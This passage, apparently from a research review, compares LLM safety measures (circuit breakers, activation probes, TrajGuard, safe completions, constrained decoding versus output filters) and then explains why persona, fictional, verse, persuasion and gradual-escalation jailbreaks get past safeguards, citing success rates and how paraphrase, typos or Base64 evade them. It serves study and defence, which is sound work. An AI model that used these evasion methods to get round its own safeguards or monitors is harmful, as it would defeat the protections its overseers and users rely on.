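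The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, with the requests removed so that the model's habit of refusing doesn't interfere. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, some proper refusals. Zou and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and trained the new version to minimise two quantities:

on harmful text: max(0, cos(original activations, new activations))

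on ordinary text: distance between original and new activations

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, or unrelated. Training pushes the activations for harmful text away from the originals and keeps those for ordinary text where they were. The maximum stops the pushing once the similarity reaches zero. At first, nearly all the weight is on the harmful text, but by the end the two quantities count equally. When the finished model starts on a harmful answer, its output should turn into a refusal or nonsense.

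Circuit breakers reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama 3 model and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model, averaged over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks. Prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama 3. PAIR, which rewords requests in plain language, was the most successful text-only attack, at 7.5% on Llama 3 and 23.3% on Mistral. It was harder to stop than GCG's strings, even though the method should not depend on wording. Schwinn (2024) later reached a 100% success rate in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* by manipulating the numbers that represent the input, which requires access to the model's weights, and concluded that the original claims may be too strong.

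### Monitoring the activations

A model's activations may contain signs of harm even when its text continues smoothly. Zhang and colleagues found a simple way to get the model to act on these signs, called Any-Depth Alignment. Chat software inserts a hidden marker at the start of each chatbot turn. Refusals in training always follow this marker, so the model strongly associates the two. Any-Depth Alignment inserts the marker again partway through the answer. The model then starts a new reply with the harmful text in its context, and usually refuses.

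Every 100 tokens or so, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues. Without this method, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 prefilled tokens, but with it the rate was over 95% after 500. A second version generates no extra tokens and instead applies a probe to the activations at the inserted marker. It refused nearly 100% of harmful continuations after up to 2,500 prefilled tokens, and cut the average success rate of attacks such as PAIR and GCG from over 50% to below 3%.

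Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, monitor the activations of the answer's own tokens. They found that a jailbreak prompt often looks much like a harmless one internally. As the model writes the answer, however, its activations drift towards those typical of harmful requests. Vicuna's drifted almost immediately, while Llama 2's took more than 37 tokens. TrajGuard follows this drift in five steps:

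1. Before deployment, the operator runs 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the model. For each group, the system records the centre and spread of the activations in the eight layers that best separate jailbreaks from ordinary text.
2. At each new token, the system measures the distance from the current activations to each centre, allowing for the spread. It subtracts the distance to the harmful centre from the distance to the harmless one, so a high score means that the answer is closer to the harmful group.
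3. Single tokens give noisy scores, so the system averages over the last eight tokens and the eight layers, leaving out extreme values. It then blends the result with the previous score.
4. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the answer. With a threshold of 2, for example, the scores 2.3, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.2 would trigger a pause only at the last one.
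5. A language model reads the prompt and the unfinished answer and judges whether they are harmful. If so, the system ends the answer. If not, it resets the score and lets the model continue.

TrajGuard mostly stops answers without changing the token probabilities, so it is a filter that reads activations. Liu and colleagues tested it on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and 12 kinds of attack. GPT-4o rated the answers, and only those with the highest harm rating counted as successful attacks, which is a lenient standard for a defence.

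| Model | Average success rate without defence | With TrajGuard | DeepInception without defence | With TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52% | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 57% | 4% | 68% | 14% |
| Mistral | 75% | 10% | 91% | 19% |
| Vicuna | 75% | 5% | 90% | 16% |

DeepInception's nested stories were among the hardest attacks to stop and took the longest to detect, at about 86 tokens on average. Most other attacks triggered a stop within 18 to 33 tokens. A fictional frame may delay the drift because the model has to set the scene before it reaches the harmful part. When Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard that they had trained on examples of this attack, DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna fell to 0%. This shows how much the judge matters, but an operator can't train a judge on attacks that don't exist yet.

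The comparison with guard models is less informative than it looks, because Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3Guard only the prompts. Qwen3Guard alone let through 7% to 9% of attacks, close to TrajGuard's figures, and it would probably have caught more if they had also given it the answers.

*Any-Depth Alignment* and *TrajGuard* disagree about where the useful signal is. Zhang and colleagues found that activations at the latest token of the answer become harder to separate into harmful and harmless as the answer gets longer, and that only the inserted marker gives a clear signal. TrajGuard relies on those latest-token activations. Averaging them over eight tokens and eight layers may explain its success, since this can make a weak signal usable. Even then, the signal isn't very precise. Without the judge in step 5, TrajGuard's false positive rate on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points,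 compared with 1 point for the full system.

### From refusals to safe completions

The methods so far mainly try to make a model refuse or stop. OpenAI has also used *deliberative alignment* to teach models to reason about what they may write, starting with o1 and o3, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) summarises the method. The developer adds the relevant safety policy to a prompt and has a reasoning model consult it before answering. Another model, which also has the policy, removes unsafe answers. The developer then trains the final model on the remaining reasoning and answers, paired with the original prompts without the policy. The model learns to recall and apply the rules on its own, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard needs the operator to supply them each time. A further stage of training rewards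 the model for refusing when it should.

Yuan and colleagues argue that when a model can only comply or refuse, its decision depends too much on how the user words the request. They gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a request for instructions. Reasoning about the policy did not help, because o3 reasoned largely about what the user seemed to intend.

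OpenAI therefore changed the training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to judge the answer more than the apparent intent behind the prompt. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a *safe completion*, which gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During training, each answer receives the reward

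r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation of the policy has s = 0 and so earns nothing, however helpful it is. Helpfulness can also come from a good alternative or a clear explanation of why the model won't do what the user asked.

In the locksmith story, to use invented scores, a scene with working instructions might have h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might have h = 0.2 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.2. A good scene that stays vague about the lock might have h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. The training favours this last answer, which would satisfy most novelists but give a burglar little help. Under a policy based on the prompt, the model would have to guess whether a novelist or a burglar was asking.

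The prompt still matters in some cases. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but requires the model to refuse even general information if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. They compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version, and also trained two smaller models that differed only in this part of their training. The second comparison is more informative because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In both, safe completions made answers safer when the request could serve good or bad purposes, and did about as well as refusals when it was openly malicious. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models were more helpful. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and prompts sampled from everyday use are weaker evidence of how the approach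 handles a determined user who keeps rewording a request.

Researchers have since tried to produce similar answers without retraining by *steering*, which adjusts a model's activations as it generates text. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that steers towards safe content suited to the category of harm. *ALTSTEER*'s own method keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the refusal towards an explanation and useful alternatives. This is more cautious than a safe completion because the model doesn't answer any part of a request it would refuse without steering.

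### Access and cost

A company that builds on someone else's chatbot can use few of these methods, because most require access to token probabilities, activations or the training process. The table lists each method's requirements and drawbacks. The XSTest figures for SafeDecoding, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding and deeper refusal training are directly comparable because they all come from Wang, Zhu and Cheng's test of the smaller Llama 2 model. The other figures come from separate tests.

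| Method | Access needed | Extra computation during use | Effect on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | Token probabilities | Almost none | Excludes harmless uses of a banned word |
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities, and weights to train the copy | 3% to 7% more time per token | False refusals on XSTest rose from 20.0% to 28.4% |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | Token probabilities, and a small model with the same vocabulary | 8% to 29% less time per token | False refusals on XSTest rose from 20.0% to 20.8% |
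| Root Defence Strategies | Activations and token probabilities | About half the normal speed, or 75% faster with a shortcut for estimating activations (Vicuna) | Average quality fell from 4.49 to 4.38 out of 5 (larger Vicuna) |
| TrajGuard | Activations | 5.2 milliseconds per token | False refusals on XSTest rose by 1.5 points from 37.0% (Vicuna) |
| Deeper refusal training | Training | None | False refusals on XSTest rose from 20.0% to 29.6% |
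| Circuit breakers | Training | None | Score on a general chat test fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10 (Llama 3) |
| Safe completions | Training, and a written policy | Time to reason before answering | More helpful than refusal training in OpenAI's tests |

The speed gains come from speculative techniques that an operator could also use without any safety method, so the safety checks themselves may still slow generation.

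Someone who downloads an open model can leave out altered decoding and monitoring. Trained behaviour comes with the weights, but it is fairly easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit how far the probabilities of the first few tokens shift, which kept the rate at 4.6% in a similar test. It cannot impose this limit on people who run the model on their own computers.

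## How do filters and generation-time constraints differ in practice?

### Stopping and steering

An output filter that waits for the finished answer can check whether the locksmith's lesson explained how to open a lock. Generation-time constraints and streaming classifiers have to act before the answer is complete, which helps explain why the streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored slightly below the version that reads whole answers. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that streaming guards stop harmless answers on sensitive subjects and do worse against jailbreaks because they lack the rest of the text.

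A constraint makes up for this because it can change the answer's direction. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) gave GPT-2, an early language model, the first line of a rhyming couplet and steered it towards a second line with the right metre, rhyme and ending. One line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the model could have written "clear", which rhymes but would have come too early. With steering, it wrote "pretty" first and then "clear". The steered model completed 44% of the couplets correctly, while GPT-2 alone completed 0%. A filter on GPT-2 alone would have rejected almost every line, because a filter can only choose among answers the model already tends to write.

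### Installing, updating and auditing

A company that builds on another firm's chatbot can filter the answers it receives, but it often can't access the token probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives this as the reason its method could not run on services such as OpenAI's at the time. According to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), OpenAI's developer interface now offers constrained decoding, which OpenAI runs itself. Filters work with models available only through such an interface, but methods such as SafeDecoding don't if the interface doesn't provide the probabilities. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, nevertheless groups decoding methods with filters as controls that suit these models.

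Filters that read text still work when the chatbot is replaced. A probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so a new version of the model needs a new probe. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding is less tied to a particular model, since its small helper model only has to share the large model's vocabulary.

An operator can change a blocklist or a written policy within minutes. Retraining a classifier takes longer. Sharma and colleagues generate training examples from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permissible content. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the chatbot. Changing the chatbot's own trained behaviour is slowest, because the developer has to retrain the chatbot and then check that nothing else has got worse.

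Filters are also easier to audit than generation-time constraints. According to the survey, some record a policy identifier, a risk score and a decision trace for every query. An auditor can rerun the same texts through the filter at a different threshold and count the decisions that change. A constraint leaves no rejected text to inspect, so the auditor has to run the model again without it to find out what it prevented. If the constraint was trained into the model, this means finding an earlier version of the model.

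Probes need far less computation than separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Separate classifiers can still keep pace with a chatbot. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports measured times of 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for several streaming guards. That was 24% to 97% of the time the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs to write a token, and 2% to 10% of the time the 70-billion-parameter version needs.

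| | Filter on the finished answer | Streaming classifier | Probe | Altered decoding | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it uses | The whole answer, often with the prompt | The answer so far, often with the prompt | Activations so far | Token probabilities, sometimes activations | The model's own computation |
| When it acts | After the last token | After each token or sentence | After each token | Before each token | Before each token |
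| What it can do | Block, replace or request a new answer | Stop the answer | Stop the answer or call a stronger check | Steer | Steer |
| Who can install it | Anyone who passes the answers on | Anyone who passes the answers on as they appear | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever can train the model |
| How to change a rule | Edit a list or policy, or retrain the filter | Usually retrain the classifier | Retrain the probe | Replace the helper model or predictor | Retrain the chatbot |
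| What an auditor can check | Blocked text and its score | Score at each token | Score at each token | Probabilities before and after, if the operator stores them | Answers only |
| Main cost | Waiting, and a second model | A second model | Very little | Often a second model at every token | Training |

An operator can combine these methods, but their mistakes add up. According to the survey, a filter and a decoding method can together suppress too many harmless answers even when each looks acceptable alone.

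### A two-word example

These practical differences are large, but they don't determine which approach lets fewer harmful answers through. To compare the approaches exactly, we can use an invented example in which every answer to some prompt starts with one of two words, A or B. A might open a step-by-step lesson, and B might open a scene in the locksmith's shop. The model writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Answers starting with A end safely with probability 0.1, and those starting with B end safely with probability 0.9. For now, we assume a judge that never makes a mistake.

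Safe answers that start with A make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of all answers, and safe answers that start with B make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. A filter that refuses whenever the judge flags an answer therefore passes 42% of answers and replaces the other 58% with refusals.

The filter could instead discard each harmful answer and have the model start again until an answer passes. This takes about 2.4 attempts on average (1/0.42). The answers that pass keep their relative frequencies, so A appears in 0.06/0.42 = 1/7 of cases and B in 0.36/0.42 = 6/7.

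If a mask replaces the filter and removes each harmful ending just before the model generates it, all the answers are again safe. But the mask does nothing at the first word, because both A and B can still lead to a safe answer. A keeps its probability of 0.6 and B its 0.4. More than half of the answers now start with A, which usually leads to a harmful ending, so the mask has to force them into safe endings the model would seldom have chosen.

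A better constraint multiplies the probability of each first word by the chance of a safe ending after it, which gives 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 1/7 and 6/7, the same probabilities as the filter with resampling.

In the last column of the table, the judge is no longer perfect. We assume it misses half of the harmful endings after A, perhaps because the fictional setting disguises them, but still catches all of those after B.

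| Method | Starts with A | Starts with B | Refused | Harmful answers if the judge misses half of those after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that refuses | 6% | 36% | 58% | 27% |
| Filter that resamples | 14% | 86% | 0% | 39% |
| Mask | 60% | 40% | 0% | 49% |
| Constraint that looks ahead | 14% | 86% | 0% | 39% |

The filter that resamples and the constraint that looks ahead still let through the same harmful answers. The mask does worse because it steers more answers onto the path where the judge is less reliable. Refusing is safer only if the user gives up or the operator intervenes. A user who resends the prompt after every refusal is resampling by hand, and the first answer that gets through is harmful 39% of the time.

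### The general argument

The agreement isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Yang and Klein derive the constraint from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new information. For a safe answer, it gives

P(next token | text so far, safe ending) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(safe ending | text so far and next token)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability. The second is the chance that the model, if it carries on from there, produces an answer the judge accepts. Call this chance c.

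The average of c over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, equals c for the text so far. After rescaling, the constraint therefore multiplies each token's ordinary probability by

c after the token / c before the token

When these fractions are multiplied over a whole answer, all the intermediate values cancel, leaving the answer's ordinary probability times c at the end, divided by c at the start. At the end, c is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. At the start, c is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, 0.42 in the example. So an accepted answer has its ordinary probability divided by 0.42 and a rejected one has probability zero, which is the same distribution that a filter that resamples produces.

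In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out this result for grammars, the formal rules that define valid computer code or other structured text. They note that drawing complete answers until one is valid, called rejection sampling, provably gives the right distribution, and that a step-by-step method gives the same distribution only if it weights each token by the chance of a valid ending.

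They also show that a simple mask can distort a model's output. They asked a model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then used a mask to enforce a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, and the share of strings that ended in 1 fell to 30%. The model often began with 0, which the grammar permits, and then had to finish 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes the cause in similar terms: the mask checks only whether the text so far is allowed, not how likely it is to lead to a good completion.

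Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that a mask gives the right probabilities if and only if every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending. In their tests on strings of balanced brackets, the gap between the masked and correct distributions reached 0.996 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The gap in the two-word example is about 0.46.

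The argument means that a constraint can't make up for a poor judge. If a judge classifies burglary instructions as harmless fiction, a system that uses it to steer unfinished stories will deliver the instructions as often as one that uses it to filter finished stories, provided the calculation is exact.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

Real systems can't calculate the chance of a safe ending exactly. Nie and colleagues prove that the calculation is #P-hard even for general grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution, and harm doesn't have a grammar. Yang and Klein distinguish rules that a program can enforce by never choosing a word that breaks them from properties such as topic and formality, which can't be enforced this way. Harm is mostly like topic and formality, so a constraint has to estimate c from an unfinished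 answer. FUDGE trains a small predictor to do this and, to save time, applies it to only the 200 most likely tokens. Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE can't guarantee the result because the predictor only estimates c and checks only those tokens.

Nie and colleagues give a limit on the damage from bad estimates. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, and the permitted tokens have an average chance m of a valid ending (weighted by their masked probabilities), then the gap at that step is at most

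δ / (m − δ)

provided that δ is smaller than m. At the first word of the example, m is 0.42. Estimates accurate to within 0.1 keep the gap below about 0.31. Suppose a jailbreak makes the model so compliant that m falls to 0.05. The same accuracy then guarantees nothing, and the estimates would have to be accurate to within 0.01 to keep the gap to 0.25. A constraint therefore needs its best estimates when an attack is working well.

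Resampling runs into trouble at the same point, but because it becomes slow. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, note that when a sampler draws single tokens until one passes, the expected number of draws is 1 divided by the chance of passing. The same holds for whole answers. If only 1% of answers are safe, the filter needs 100 attempts on average. An operator who allows five will refuse about 95% of the time, though that may be the best response to such a prompt anyway. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a more efficient sampler that keeps the exact distribution, but such methods are for rules that a program can check.

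The estimate also depends on which model continues the text. Kavumba and colleagues trained a streaming guard, StreamGuard, to forecast harm. For each unfinished answer, they had four language models write four continuations each, scored the results with Qwen3Guard and trained the guard to predict the average score. When they used only Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model for the continuations, the guard flagged 93.8% of harmful answers by the end of the first harmful sentence. With a Qwen model of similar size, it flagged 85.9%. The chatbot that StreamGuard protects may not be any of these models, and a jailbroken chatbot may continue a text very differently from all of them.

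Filters and constraints rarely use the same judge. Llama Guard, for example, learned to classify content from labelled conversations, while SafeDecoding has no explicit judge and relies on a safety-tuned copy of the chatbot. If one of these systems stops a reframed request and the other doesn't, the difference may come from their training data rather than from when they intervene. A fair comparison of filters and constraints would have to use the same judge for both.

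Judges can also differ in whether they read the text or the chatbot's activations. The chatbot computes its activations from the same tokens that a text classifier sees, so an ideal classifier could in principle work out everything they contain, but actual classifiers are far from ideal. When an answer uses code words, the chatbot presumably has to keep track of what they stand for, and a probe, which reads the activations, may pick this up when a separate classifier does not. On jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers. This advantage comes from access to the model's activations, which both a filter and a constraint can use.

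### Filters that run during generation

Some streaming classifiers already calculate most of what a constraint needs, but don't use it to steer the answer. StreamGuard's forecast of harm, for example, is an estimate of 1 − c. An operator could turn the filter into a version of FUDGE by applying it to each candidate for the next token and multiplying the token's probability by the estimated chance of a safe ending. Scoring 200 candidates one after another at 2.4 milliseconds each would take about half a second per token, although scoring them in parallel would be faster. Lipkin and colleagues reduce the equivalent computation for fixed rules by drawing a token first and checking only that one. If it fails, their method removes it and draws again. This gives the same result as a mask without testing the whole vocabulary, which may exceed 100,000 tokens.

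Some streaming scores are meant to detect harm that has already appeared, rather than forecast it. Suppose two conversations in a training set begin identically, and one turns harmful while the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, which is the right forecast. Cunningham and colleagues wanted their probe to treat such an opening as harmless, so they changed the training to give most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. This suits a filter that should stop an answer only once something harmful has appeared. If an operator used the same score to weight the next token, it would act much like the mask in the two-word example, because it would give A a low harm score.

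The division also depends on what happens after a flag and how far back the system can go. Some streaming filters only end the answer, whereas CARE's new attempts also influence the text that follows. Once the user has seen the word A, the system can redraw only the ending. Even if it redraws until the answer passes the judge, A still opens 60% of answers, as it does with the mask. To reach 1/7 and 6/7, the filter would have to hold back the whole answer. *SentGuard* (2026) falls in between, checking each sentence before releasing it while the chatbot continues writing. The more text a system holds back, the more freely it can choose a different beginning.

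Developers may eventually combine the two approaches more closely. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one next step for their system is to feed the classifiers' signals directly into the procedure that picks each token.

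## Why do role-play, hypotheticals and gradual escalation get past safeguards?

Filters and constraints both depend on recognising harm, and users can disguise it in many ways. Most of these disguises fall into six families, which the table illustrates with a request for a burglary lesson.

| Family | What the user changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Who gives the answer | The chatbot plays a character who has no rules |
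| Fictional, academic or hypothetical setting | What the answer is for | The lesson becomes a scene in a novel or an exercise for a criminology course |
| Style | How the request is written | The request becomes a poem about a stubborn door |
| Persuasion | Why the chatbot should comply | The user claims to be locked out with a child inside |
| Gradual escalation | The order of the conversation | The user starts with the history of locks and moves towards one particular lock |
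| Splitting | The size of each request | The user asks separately about the parts of a lock, the tools and their use |

Users often combine these. A character without rules may narrate a story, for example, and the story may unfold over ten messages.

### Two weaknesses in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that researchers still use to explain why jailbreaks work. One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict in everyday use, but a jailbreak can make them conflict. The user combines a harmful question with harmless instructions about what role to play, what format to use or how to begin the answer. A refusal would break these instructions, which training generally penalises. If the model follows them, its answer begins agreeably,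 which makes a refusal unlikely, as in a prefilling attack.

A stated purpose can also create this conflict between helpfulness and safety. Phrases such as "for educational purposes" and "for research" make helping seem more important and safety less so, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026).

The other cause is *mismatched generalisation*. A model's general training covers a wide range of text, including poems, legal documents, computer code and many languages. Its safety training uses far fewer examples and a narrower range of styles. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

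A model can be easier to attack because it understands more. The clearest example is Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 answered 34% of harmful requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the encoding. Base64 is an encoding rather than a reframing, but a request written as a poem or a theological debate may succeed for the same reason.

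Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own red teaming. To check their explanation, they changed individual parts of an attack. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven of the 32 requests when told to start with an agreeable sentence, compared with two when told to start with "Hello!". Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal worked on eight requests, and the opposite rules worked on none. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the specific instructions mattering. Combined attacks were much more effective, and the best one succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4. For both models, every request got a harmful answer under at least one attack.

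Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they couldn't examine how OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail against particular attacks. The causes can also overlap. For example, a poem that ends in an instruction is unusual text and also gives the model a literary task to complete.

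If this explanation is right, making models larger won't solve the problem by itself. Competing objectives come from the training method, which balances safety against other goals whatever the model's size. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because each new ability gives users another way to put a request. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a small filter that can't interpret an allegory is unlikely to recognise instructions hidden in one.

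### Characters without rules

In a "Do Anything Now" prompt, the user describes a character that can do anything, says repeatedly that the developer's rules don't apply to it, and tells the model to stay in that role. In some versions, the character loses points for refusing. In others, the user asks for two answers, one from the ordinary chatbot and one from its unrestricted opposite, or claims that the model is running in a developer mode.

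*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt, though longer jailbreaks weren't clearly more successful.

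Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, then tried each combination five times on each of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna.

Jailbreak prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 41.0% and 44.2% for the same questions without a jailbreak. The rates without a jailbreak are high because the policy also covered subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, and the models answered most of those questions anyway. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, which GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of the time when asked directly, 51.7% on average with a jailbreak and 100% with the best one.

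OpenAI's later updates to GPT-3.5 cut the jailbreaks' average success rate from 67.1% for the June 2023 version to 10.3% for the November version. The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum was placed inside one of the jailbreaks that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. If so, it probably responded to the wording of the prompts more than the harm in the questions. The success rate of the most effective jailbreak rose from 47.7% to about 70% when another language model paraphrased it, and to 85.7% when the researchers introduced typos into 10% of the words.

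All six models are now old, and developers have since trained their models against this kind of prompt. *AMT-X* (2026) states that safety training has made "Do Anything Now", role-play and hypothetical framings much less effective, although variants still circulate. Attackers have largely moved to less obvious disguises.

### Stories, exercises and verse

A fictional or academic setting gives harmful content a function in a legitimate task, so the request doesn't have to claim that the rules are suspended. The scene needs realistic detail, the exercise needs a solution, or the old manuscript needs an interpretation. Hypotheticals work similarly. The user asks what would happen in an imagined case, but a sufficiently detailed answer also explains what would happen in a real one.

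A change of style can get a request past safeguards even without a story or a hypothetical. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote 20 poems in English or Italian, each describing a dangerous task through imagery and ending with an explicit instruction. On average, 62% of the models' answers to these poems were harmful.

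They then took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite them as verse. It was given five of the handwritten poems as examples of style and told to keep the original request and add nothing to make it more harmful or effective. Each tested model received every prompt once in prose and once in verse. Three open models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The success rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse. This test is more informative than the one with handwritten poems because every poem can be compared with a prose version.

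| Model | 20 handwritten poems | 1,200 prompts in prose | The same prompts in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 95% | 7.5% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

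In the larger test, verse raised the attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points for models from DeepSeek, Google and Qwen, but hardly affected those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The weakness is therefore not inherent in every language model, or at least developers can greatly reduce it. Well-chosen poems were still far more effective than automatically generated ones against Claude Opus 4.1, so a low average doesn't rule out a high success rate for a skilled writer.

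Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that smaller models resist harmful requests in verse better, perhaps because they fail to interpret the metaphors. This would fit mismatched generalisation, but the evidence is mixed. In the larger test, the attack success rate rose with model size within the GPT-5 family, from 1.5% to 3.7% to 6.1%. However, the rate was 23.3% for the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and 8.9% for the larger, and the smaller of two Qwen models also did worse than the larger. The study doesn't establish whether metaphor, rhythm, unusual vocabulary or narrative makes the attacks work.

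The same research group then asked whether poetry was a special case. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) again started from AILuminate prompts, but had a model rewrite them in five other ways, as scholarly tasks: analyzing a cyberpunk tale, translating bureaucratic language, interpreting a fragmented text, resolving a theological debate, or giving a psychological reading of a rambling memoir. Each version keeps the harmful goal, and completing the task leads to the output that a user could have requested directly.

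Across 31 models from 11 developers, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time with the original prompts and about 55% with the rewritten ones. Rewriting the request as a theological debate was the most effective, at 65%, and rewriting it as a memoir was the least, at 37%. The rewritten prompts succeeded least often against Anthropic's models, at about 17%, compared with about 42% for OpenAI's and above 65% for those of several other developers. Newer models, including ones that resisted the automatically generated poems fairly well, still fail when the request is unusual enough.

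Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusals depend too much on familiar wording. That is plausible, since the same models refused nearly all the direct versions. But the rewritten prompts also give the model a demanding task that competes with refusing, in addition to using unfamiliar language. The benchmark exploits, by design, both of the causes that Wei and colleagues proposed, so it can't show how much each one contributes.

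### How a conversation leads to a harmful answer

Like the families described so far, persuasion can fit into a single message. A user might claim expertise, describe an emergency, appeal to sympathy or argue for an exception. *PsychJail* (2026) studied persuasion over several messages and found that the opening message largely determined whether it succeeded. Appeals to commitment and relationship had a substantial effect on only one of the models tested, Mistral-7B, a small open model.

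Gradual escalation depends more on the order of the messages. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a comparison of such attacks, write the chatbot's reply at turn *t* as

r_t = M(q_t | H_t₋₁)

where M is the model, q_t is the user's new message and H_t₋₁ is the history, meaning all earlier messages and replies. A check that reads one message at a time sees only q_t. Suppose a user has asked about the history of locks and the chatbot has listed four designs. The next message is "Tell me more about the second one", and the one after that is "How did people deal with it when they lost the key?" Neither contains anything to block, because the subject is in the chatbot's own reply. The chatbot reads the whole history and knows exactly what "it" refers to.

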